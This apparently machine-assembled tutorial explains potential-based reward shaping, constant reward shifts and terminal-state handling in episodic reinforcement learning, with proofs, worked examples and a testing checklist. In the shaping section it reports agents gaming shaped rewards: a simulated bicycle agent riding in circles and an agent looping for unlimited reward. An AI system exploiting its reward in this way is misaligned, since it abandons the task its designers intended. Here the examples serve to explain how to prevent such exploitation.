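# Potential-based reward shaping and equivalent rewards when episode lengths vary

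## How episodes end, and what makes two rewards equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns by trial and error to make the total large. The designer of a task can usually choose these numbers in several sensible ways. They may add extra rewards as hints so that the agent learns faster, or move all the rewards up or down into a convenient range. Sometimes a second program estimates the rewards from human judgements or demonstrations instead. The individual numbers then differ from the intended ones, but they may still lead to the same best behaviour. Two rewards are equivalent if they always lead to the same best behaviour.

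Potential-based reward shaping is the best-known way to add hints. It gives every state of the environment a number, called its potential, and adds roughly the rise in potential over each step to that step's reward. In tasks that discount later rewards and go on forever, neither this nor adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the best behaviour. But many tasks end, often at a time that depends on the agent's choices. In those tasks, either change can make a different behaviour best unless the designer handles the end of the episode carefully.

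### The decision process and the return

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities.

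The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over a run, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

T is the number of steps, which is infinite if the run never stops. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second, and 0.81 on the third. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

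Discounting keeps the sum of endless rewards finite. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting (γ = 1), the same sum grows without limit, so an undiscounted task needs some guarantee that the total stays finite. For this case, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, assumes either that the process runs for a limited number of steps or that the agent can reach a goal state from anywhere and receives zero reward once there and negative rewards everywhere else.

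### How a run stops

An episode is one run from a starting state. In MountainCar, a small standard test problem, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. The hilltop and the fallen pole are terminal states, after which the agent collects no further reward. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, uses these problems as examples of endings that mark success and failure. Such endings speed up training because the agent spends no time in situations where its actions no longer matter. But a person has to design the ending condition by hand, so it carries information about the reward the designer had in mind.

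Other tasks inherently last a set number of steps, like a timed match. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the time limit is then part of the environment, and that the agent needs to see the remaining time as part of the state. In their simplest example, an agent in state A can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where every further step gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts T steps, the best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent that cannot see the remaining time, and so always makes the same choice in A, can do no better than always staying. The Farama Foundation's guide for Gymnasium users, *Handling Time Limits*, accordingly treats this kind of time limit as an ordinary termination.

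Truncation looks the same as termination from outside, but the task itself has no time limit. The experimenter cuts the episode off after some number of steps, usually to restart the agent somewhere new and give it more varied experience. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the widely used library of environments, illustrates the difference with a racing car that has to complete a number of laps. If the task terminates after the last lap, it doesn't matter whether the car is about to crash just beyond the finishing line, because that crash will never happen. If the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which earns it less reward within the laps that count but makes its driving safer near the end.

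Many algorithms evaluate a step by adding its reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state. After termination that value is 0, but after truncation the algorithm should keep using its estimate. For example, if every step earns 1 and the task could continue forever, then with γ = 0.99 every state has a value of 100. On the last step before a cut-off, the correct figure is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but an algorithm that treats the cut-off as termination uses 1 instead.

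Pardo and colleagues found that the two treatments produced visibly different behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the time limit was a real ending and the agent could see the time remaining, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself down at the last moment to gain distance. An agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, with the cut-off treated as truncation, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

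An environment has a fixed horizon if every episode lasts the same number of steps, and a variable horizon if episodes end at different times depending on what the agent does. An environment with a time limit can have either. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices in simulated walking tasks, gives 1,000 steps as the default limit in two common simulators. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has only this limit, so every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hopper, Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid also have a natural terminal condition, and a clumsy agent may never get near the limit. These are among the standard benchmarks, so variable horizons are common in practice.

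### Writing a finite episode as an endless one

Much of the theory of reward equivalence concerns runs that never stop. To apply it to finite episodes, theorists add an absorbing state, written ⊥. The process enters ⊥ after the episode ends, and every action there leads back to ⊥ with a reward of 0. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes an endless run with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The return is the same at any discount factor, so a formula for endless runs also covers finite episodes.

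The zero is easy to take for bookkeeping. It is in fact a convention with consequences, as one can see by trying another number. Suppose each step in ⊥ carried a reward k. An episode that ended after T steps would then collect an additional

$$\gamma^{T} k + \gamma^{T+1} k + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{T} k}{1-\gamma}$$

and this amount depends on T. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, stopping after one step adds 9 to the return, while stopping after three steps adds 7.29. The agent would have a reason to finish early that the original task did not give it. (Without discounting, any k other than 0 makes the sum infinite.)

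The convention causes the most harm when a program learns the reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many methods for imitating an expert assign zero to absorbing states, often implicitly, while using a learned formula for the reward at earlier steps. One common formula can produce only positive rewards, so it gives the agent a bonus for staying in the episode regardless of what the expert did. This makes it a poor fit for tasks the agent should finish quickly. Another common formula can produce only negative rewards, which encourages the agent to end the episode early even when it should keep going. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm learns a reward for the absorbing state too, instead of fixing it at zero.

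This convention also affects the average reward, a natural measure of performance for tasks that go on forever. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) note in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that every policy that eventually terminates has a long-run average reward of exactly zero, because the rewards before termination are averaged with an endless run of zeros. The average reward therefore cannot distinguish a good terminating policy from a bad one.

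### What "equivalent" can mean

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between reward functions. Two rewards may have the same optimal policies, or they may rank all policies in the same order. Rewards that rank all policies in the same order also have the same optimal policies, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, if three policies have returns 3, 2 and 1 under one reward and 3, 1 and 2 under another, the first policy is optimal under both rewards, but the order of the other two changes.

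An agent's second choice matters once the task changes. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The mistake goes unnoticed while A is available, but when it isn't, the agent pursues C, the outcome the user likes least.

A claim that two rewards are equivalent must therefore specify the tasks on which they agree. The weaker requirement is that they agree under a single transition function. Skalse and Abate observe that the reward for a step that can never occur can then take any value, and that rewards can be shifted among the possible results of an action as long as the expected reward stays the same. For example, if an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and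 2. If the probabilities change to 90 and 10 per cent, the expected rewards become 3.6 and 2, which may well change what the agent should do.

Gleave and colleagues set a stronger requirement, that two rewards have the same optimal policies for every possible transition function and every distribution of starting states, with the states, actions and discount factor held fixed. This requirement suits a reward intended for reuse, because the environment in which a program learned the reward is seldom exactly the one in which the agent will act. An equivalence class is the set of all reward functions that count as interchangeable under a stated set of transformations.

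The literature usually treats these transformations as harmless:

- Positive scaling: multiply every reward by the same number λ greater than 0.
- Potential-based shaping: choose a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every step.
- Constant shift: add the same number c, positive or negative, to the reward of every step.

A 1999 theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, their distance between rewards, to ignore shaping, scaling and constant shifts. Their formal definition of equivalence includes only scaling and shaping, because in a discounted task that never ends, which is their setting, a suitable constant potential produces any constant shift. Skalse and Abate likewise define a trajectory as an infinite path.

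### The two-path example

A small task shows that the setting matters. The agent makes only one choice, at the start, between two paths. The path "short" takes one step, with reward 2, to a terminal state. The path "long" takes three steps, with reward 1 on each, and passes through two intermediate states to a different terminal state. The horizon is variable because an episode lasts one step or three, depending on the choice.

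Without discounting, "short" has a return of 2 and "long" a return of 3. At γ = 0.9 the return of "short" is still 2, because its only reward arrives at once, and that of "long" is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Either way "long" is best. (Heavy discounting would reverse this without any change to the rewards: below γ ≈ 0.618, the sum 1 + γ + γ² falls short of 2.)

Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change how "short" and "long" rank. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step before the end, a constant shift with c = −1, leaves a reward of 1 for the single step of "short" and 0 for each of the three steps of "long". The reward after the episode ends stays at zero.

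| Reward function | γ | Return of "short" | Return of "long" | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | long |
| Original | 0.9 | 2 | 2.71 | long |
| Original × 10 | 1 | 20 | 30 | long |
| Original − 1 per step | 1 | 1 | 0 | short |
| Original − 1 per step | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | short |

The shift reverses which path is better, with and without discounting. An agent that learns perfectly from the shifted reward will always take the short path. Under the original reward with γ = 1, its return is then 2 instead of a possible 3.

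## Adding a shaping term without changing the best policy

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) repeats their account that the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap earned it more reward, because it lost nothing while heading away from the goal.

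Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right between positions, a move right gives 2 and a move left gives −1. Each round trip then gives a total of 1, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth forever. The designer can prevent this by giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. This still adds 3 for a move right, but it also subtracts 3 for a move left, so a round trip totals −2, as it did with the original rewards.

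### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works for any potential. The designer adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward of every step. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward is then optimal under the old one, and the reverse also holds. Without discounting the theorem needs two further conditions, which Klassen restates: the task has an absorbing state with no further reward, and every policy reaches that state with probability 1 from anywhere.

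The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the first reward and the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

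$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task with Q − Φ in place of Q, so the action values of the shaped task are Q' = Q − Φ. Within one state, Φ(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting it cannot change which action is best. The identity also holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

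The identity also helps in choosing a potential. If Φ(s) equals the optimal value of s, every state of the shaped task has an optimal value of 0, and the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, but an estimate can give much of the same benefit. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent crosses a square grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward still to come.

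Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary in a limited sense. Any other added term may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The result rules out any other form that is safe for all possible transition probabilities, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that it does not rule out every other kind of hint. Someone who knows the transition probabilities has more freedom because, as Grześ points out, an added reward of any form is harmless if its expected value is the same for every state and action.

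### What is left over when an episode stops

The proof makes an unstated assumption about how episodes end. Suppose s' is a terminal state, whose value in the original task is 0. The last equation then gives it a value of −Φ(s') in the shaped task. A program that stops the episode at s' gives it a value of 0, which matches only if Φ(s') = 0.

In the endless version of the task the two agree, because the shaping continues after the end. Each step in the absorbing state ⊥ adds γΦ(⊥) − Φ(⊥), or −(1 − γ)Φ(⊥), and with discounting these small amounts sum to exactly −Φ(⊥). An agent in a real episode never stays to pay them. (At γ = 1 each of them is zero, so the identity Q' = Q − Φ then requires Φ(⊥) = 0.)

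Grześ calculates what remains by adding up the shaping terms over an episode of N steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. For instance, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). Hence

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

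Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so subtracting it lowers every policy's return from that state by the same amount. The other term, γ^N Φ(s_N), depends on the agent's choices, which affect both the state in which the episode ends and the number of steps N. In a discounted task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero as N grows if the potential is bounded, so the theorem needs no condition on endings there.

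Grześ gives an example with one decision in which shaping changes the best choice. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter terminal state g₁ for a reward of 0 or terminal state g₂ for a reward of 100. The designer has mistakenly given g₁ a potential of 1000 and g₂ a potential of 10. The shaped returns are 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so g₁ becomes the better choice when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

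In an earlier thesis, Grześ had proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step. This doesn't work, because the sum then stops one state earlier and leaves γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)), which can also differ between paths. Keeping the last shaping term but setting Φ(s_N) to 0 in it does work. The last step then adds −Φ(s_(N−1)), which cancels any gain or loss from changes in potential along the way.

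### Which terminal potentials are safe

With a potential of zero at every end, the leftover term vanishes at any discount factor, whenever and wherever the episode stops. The two-path example shows the accounts balancing. Let the start have potential 0 and the two intermediate states of "long" have potentials 1 and 2. At γ = 0.9 the shaped rewards on "long" are

- 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 1.9
- 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8
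- 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1

and their discounted sum is 1.9 + 1.62 − 0.81 = 2.71, the original return. "Short" keeps its return of 2.

If every terminal state has the same potential C and there is no discounting, each episode that ends gains C, so the ranking does not change. Grześ reaches the same result through linear programming. For tasks that always reach a goal, shaping adds each goal's potential multiplied by the probability of ending there. Those probabilities sum to 1, so a non-zero terminal potential is safe in general only if it is the same at every goal. Klassen's row of positions meets this condition because it has only one goal, with potential 9.

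The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy depends on every episode ending. Suppose an agent can either stop, for a reward of −1, or wait forever, for a total reward of 0. Without shaping, waiting is better. If the terminal state has a potential of 2 and the waiting state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 2 to the reward for stopping. Stopping then yields 1 and becomes the better choice.

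With discounting, a shared potential C can change the best policy even if every episode ends, because the agent receives γ^N C, which is worth more the sooner it arrives. In the two-path example at γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 2 + 0.9C for "short" and 2.71 + 0.729C for "long". "Short" has the higher return when 0.171C exceeds 0.71, so any C above about 4.15 reverses the choice.

| γ | Potential at the end of "short" | Potential at the end of "long" | Shaped return of "short" | Shaped return of "long" | Best path |
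|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.71 | long |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 5.63 | long |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.36 | short |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | long |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | short |

A positive C rewards finishing early, and a negative C rewards finishing late. Both incentives are unrelated to the hints the designer meant to give. This also matters for distances such as EPIC, which are unaffected by shaping.

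If every episode lasts the same number of steps, γ^N is the same for all of them, and a shared C doesn't change the best policy at any discount factor. Potentials that differ between final states still can, because the agent can choose which state it ends in. In the two-state task from Pardo and colleagues, the best plan is to stay in A and jump to B on the last step for a reward of 1. Suppose A has a potential of 2, B has a potential of 0, and γ = 1. Staying in A throughout then has a shaped return of 0, while jumping on the last step has a shaped return of 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The agent now does best by never jumping, however long the episode is.

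Discounting makes this distortion small in the return from the start of a long episode, but not near the end. At γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the factor γ^N is about 0.00004. Ten steps from the end, the factor is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the agent may well act differently there.

### Time limits

Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to any state where an episode ends, even if the experimenter cut the episode off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes where it is not the last. This advice is right for an algorithm that counts no reward after the cut-off, but it harms one that treats the cut-off as truncation.

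The reason follows from combining Pardo and colleagues' formula for truncation with the one above. They estimate the value of the starting state as the return up to the cut-off plus γ^N times the estimated value of the final state. In a shaped task, a correct estimate for the final state is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), where V is its value in the original task. Adding this to the shaped return gives

$$G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^N\big(V(s_N) - \Phi(s_N)\big) = G + \gamma^N V(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

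The leftover term disappears even though the designer has not set the potential to zero. If the designer does set it to zero, −γ^N Φ(s_N) remains, and the algorithm learns to avoid promising states only because the episode was cut off there.

The earlier endless task gives a reward of 1 per step, so each state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. If the potential is 40 everywhere, the correct shaped value is 60. The table shows the value an algorithm would assign to the last step before the cut-off.

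| Potential at the cut-off | Estimate of future value | Value of the last step | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept at 40 | included | 0.6 + 59.4 = 60 | a task that continues |
| set to 0 | included | −39 + 59.4 = 20.4 | neither |
| set to 0 | left out | −39 | a task that really ends there |
| kept at 40 | left out | 0.6 | neither |

The potential should be zero exactly where the algorithm treats the future value as zero. Algorithms that learn only from complete returns, without adding a value estimate at the end, need the potential to be zero wherever an episode is cut off, although they are then learning the time-limited task.

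The treatment of cut-offs affects results even without shaping. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from including the estimate at time limits, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the limit more readily. Including the estimate while also following Grześ's rule exactly produces the case in the second row of the table.

### What zero terminal potentials cost

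Potential-based shaping can have the same effect on Q-learning as changing its initial values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects an entry after each step. Bahrpeyma gives the exact form of the result, which Wiewiora proved in 2003. Suppose one Q-learner receives shaping and starts with all entries at 0, while another receives no shaping and starts with entries equal to Φ(s). If both go through the same experience, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). They also act identically if adding the same number to every action's value in a state doesn't affect how they choose. This is true of the common rule of usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise taking a random one.

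The equivalence also requires the potential to be zero at terminal states, because the unshaped learner values those states at 0 and never revises them. Under this condition, the equivalence shows the limits of shaping, since a hint is only a first guess that experience gradually overwrites.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) object in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that fixing the final potential at 0 can make the hint too weak. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, every episode that misses the goal then has a shaped return of −Φ(s₀), whether the agent finished next to the goal or far from it. Total returns therefore contain no information about progress until the agent first succeeds, which may take very long in a large environment.

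They therefore keep the terminal potentials and accept that the shaped task may have a different best policy. They run two learners side by side. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second learns from the same steps with the original reward and supplies the final policy. It must use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about the best policy from actions that another policy chose. As long as the first learner keeps trying every action with some probability, the second converges to an optimal policy of the original task.

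Cipollone and colleagues tested this on a grid of eight connected rooms. They took the potential from the solution of a simpler map in which each room was a single state. With the same potential, an agent with zero terminal potentials learned noticeably more slowly than their agent. Plain Q-learning without shaping did not converge in reasonable time. When they added passages to the simpler map that did not exist in the grid, their agent learned more slowly but still reached the desired policy.

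The experiment supports the objection for sparse rewards, and the remedy is sound, but convergence in the limit does not guarantee that the second learner does well after a limited amount of experience that it did not choose. When the failed episodes end only because of a training time limit, a simpler option is to use an algorithm that includes future value at cut-offs. This algorithm needs no second learner and can keep the potential at cut-offs, as the calculation above shows, so the potential must be zero only where episodes truly end.

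Grześ himself describes how zeros would remove the benefit of shaping in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and plans with it. R-max treats any state it has not visited often enough as the end of an episode, with a very high value. If these states all have zero potential, shaping has no effect on where the agent explores. Grześ proves that they can safely have any potential of zero or more, which directs the agent towards the more promising ones. The distortion disappears once the agent has explored a state enough, because R-max then stops treating it as an end.

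### Several agents

When several agents learn together, shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Potential-based shaping preserves them in discounted games that never end, but Grześ shows that a nonzero potential at a terminal state can create a new equilibrium.

In his example, two agents play a two-step game. The first agent can choose a safe branch, which earns 9, or a risky one, where the agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Ending on the loss is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by taking the safe branch. But if the losing end state has a large enough potential M, and every other state has 0, both agents do best to reach that state, so ending there becomes an equilibrium. Without discounting, any M above 20 makes the mismatch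 worth more than the 10 for matching. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the game removes the new equilibrium.

### Potentials that change, and bonuses that depend on history

So far the potential has been a fixed function of the state. Designers often want to improve it during training, and Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this need not change the best policy. If Φ_k is the version in use at step k, the term to add is

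$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The sum still telescopes because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, using the same version of the potential both times. The condition on episode endings also still applies. Bahrpeyma states it as a requirement that the terminal potential, conventionally zero, not depend on the agent's actions.

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so the stored shaping rewards become outdated when the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential from a model that compares two images and picks the one closer to the goal. They recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer whenever they retrain the potential. They also set the potential to 0 at terminal states and keep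 it below 0.9 elsewhere. With a goal reward of 1, the step into the goal always earns at least 0.1 even after the potential drops to 0, so the agent still has an immediate incentive to finish.

Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 result to support their claim that retraining does not change the best policy. Bahrpeyma doubts that the result applies. If the program updates only Φ(s') in a stored step and keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, each version of the buffer is a valid shaped task, but the algorithm learns a succession of different tasks, and the 2012 theorem concerns a single task. Updating both seems much less dangerous, since all of those tasks have the same best policies. The theorem also does not settle whether a neural network learns reliably while its targets keep changing.

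Other bonuses depend on the whole history of a run. Intrinsic motivation, for example, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, with a bonus that shrinks on each visit. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these cases. Φ can depend on anything, as long as the expected value of γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action at step t. An ordinary state potential that is set to zero at the end of the run satisfies this condition. So do other potentials for which both terms depend on the action but their difference does not.

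They use this freedom to convert nearly any bonus into a harmless one. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last step, where it pays them all back:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

The repayment exactly equals the bonuses when discounted to the start of the episode. The method requires that a bonus not depend on later actions. A second version first subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus, so the agent does not learn to associate the end of every episode with a large penalty.

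Forbes and colleagues tested repayment with and without averaging in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the setting where the bonus most often changed the best policy, the agent with the plain bonus converged after 6.07 million steps and then took an average of 62.0 steps per episode. The agent with repayment and averaging converged after 1.26 million steps and then took an average of 51.2 per episode. The agent with no bonus and the agent with repayment but no averaging both failed to converge. In an easier setting, where the bonus seldom did harm, the agent without a bonus converged most slowly but ended with the shortest episodes. Repayment therefore needed averaging to work in the harder tasks, even though both versions are equally safe in theory.

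Cancelling all the bonuses at the end can require a very large correction in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps requires subtracting about 23,000 on the last. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that the method failed for this reason in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where the agent never scored. Phasing the bonus out during training, another way to protect the best policy, worked at first, but scores fell quickly as the bonus approached zero.

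The new method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of the value of the task reward and of the bonus, and adjusts the bonus instead of using the potential form. If an action looks worse than the current policy by the task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus enough that the action still looks worse in total. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it so. This does not contradict the 1999 necessity result, which concerns a fixed term that must be safe in every environment, because ADOPS corrects its bonus with estimates from the environment at hand.

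The proof assumes that value estimates are reasonably accurate and that training settles only on stable policies, roughly those that changing a single action in a single state would not clearly improve. In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for a version that introduced the correction gradually. The guarantee is less direct than a telescoping sum, which can be checked with arithmetic, but a useful method must also let the agent score.

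### Implementing and testing a shaping term

For an ordinary potential, the following procedure covers the cases above.

1. List every way an episode can stop, and mark each as a true end or a cut-off. Check that the software reports them separately.

2. Compute γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with the same γ that the learning algorithm uses. On a step into a true end, replace Φ(s') with 0 but keep −Φ(s). If a neural network supplies the potential, impose the zero in code, because training will not produce it reliably.

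3. At a cut-off, keep Φ(s') if the algorithm includes an estimate of future value there, and set it to 0 if it does not.

4. Record complete episodes and calculate the shaped return minus the original return plus Φ(s₀). After a true end the result should be 0, up to rounding. After a cut-off with the potential kept, it should be γ^N Φ(s_N). This test takes a few lines of code and catches a missing final term, a wrong discount factor and most errors in pairing states.

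5. Solve a small task exactly with and without shaping and compare the best policies. The task should have at least two end states and paths of different lengths. The two-path example will do, with a potential of 10 at both ends before the code applies its zeros. If the code fails to apply them, the choice flips at γ = 0.9.

6. Train with a deliberately bad potential as well as the intended one. Bahrpeyma recommends misleading signals of this kind, along with checks for profitable loops. A bad potential may slow learning badly, but in a small task that the algorithm can solve completely, it should not change the final policy.

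7. Treat the size and offset of the potential as settings to tune. Adding 10 to every non-terminal potential at γ = 0.99 changes each ordinary step by −0.1 and the last one by −10. The best policy stays the same, but the rewards early in training look quite different, and Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which such an offset measurably affected learning with neural networks.

8. Log the task reward and the shaping term separately, and judge the finished policy by the task reward alone. If the potential changes during training, store the version that applied to each step, and repeat one training run with the potential frozen to see whether the updates help.

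## Adding or subtracting a constant at every step

In a discounted task that never ends, adding the same number c to the reward of every step is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the same potential k, the shaping term on each step is γk − k, and this equals c when

$$k = \frac{c}{\gamma - 1}$$

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c at every step is equivalent to shaping with the same potential k in every state. With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, for instance, k is 10, and shaping adds 9 − 10 = −1 at each step. Shaping lowers every state's value by its potential, so every value changes by −k, which equals c/(1 − γ). *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the same thing directly from the Bellman equation. If every value rises by d, the next state's discounted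 value rises by γd, and an extra reward of (1 − γ)d per step supplies the rest. The differences between action values stay the same, and so does the best policy.

The argument holds only if the potential is k everywhere, including after the episode ends. In a real episode, the value after the end is 0, and k is 0 only if c is 0. Adding a nonzero c at every step is therefore equivalent to shaping with the same nonzero potential at every terminal state. As shown in the previous section, a shared terminal potential above about 4.15 reverses the order of the two paths in the example at γ = 0.9. A shift of −1 is equivalent to a potential of 10, so it reverses the order too.

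### How a shift favours long or short episodes

An episode of T steps collects the constant T times, so its return changes by

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = \frac{c\,(1-\gamma^{T})}{1-\gamma}$$

or by cT without discounting. A positive shift adds more to long episodes, and a negative shift takes more from them. The reward scale in such a task has a zero point, the level at which one more step is worth neither more nor less than having ended. The shift moves every reward before the end relative to that level and leaves the reward after the end where it was.

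Suppose option A has return G_A and lasts T_A steps, while option B has return G_B and lasts longer, T_B steps. Setting the two shifted returns equal gives the shift at which the options swap places:

$$c^{*} = \frac{(G_A - G_B)(1-\gamma)}{\gamma^{T_A}-\gamma^{T_B}} \qquad\text{or, at } \gamma = 1,\qquad c^{*} = \frac{G_A - G_B}{T_B - T_A}$$

The shorter option is better when the constant is below c*, and the longer option is better when it is above. In the two-path example without discounting, c* is (2 − 3)/(3 − 1) = −0.5. At γ = 0.9, it is −0.71 × 0.1/0.171, or about −0.415. The shift of −1 in the first section is well below both values.

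With more than two options, each option's shifted return is a linear function of c, with a steeper slope for longer episodes. Lowering c can therefore only move the best choice towards shorter episodes. If an option's length is random, the expected value of γ^T replaces γ^T in the formula, so the average length alone does not determine how much the shift adds. At γ = 0.9, a shift of 1 adds 1.9 to an option that always takes two steps, but only 1.855 on average to one that takes one or three steps with equal probability.

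Discounting limits the effect when both episodes are long. At γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds only about 0.004 more to the return of a 2,000-step episode than to that of a 1,000-step episode. But if an agent can end the episode on its next step, the shift adds 1 if it stops and nearly 100 if it carries on that long, so even a small shift can still change whether it stops.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. An agent crosses a grid to a goal with a reward of −1 on every step, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 1 makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good. Adding 2 makes every reward 1, so the agent does best to stay away from the goal. In CartPole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Subtracting 2 makes each of these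 rewards −1, so the agent does best to drop the pole immediately.

### The correction on the last step

The equivalence with shaping also provides the repair. The potential stays at c/(γ − 1) before the end and becomes 0 at every terminal state. An ordinary step still adds c, but the step that ends the episode adds 0 − c/(γ − 1), so it must receive

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{in place of}\quad c$$

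The amount added at the last step is c/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving c on that step and every later step forever. The constant therefore adds the same discounted total to an episode that ends as to one that never ends. For c = −1 and γ = 0.9, the amount added at the last step is −10.

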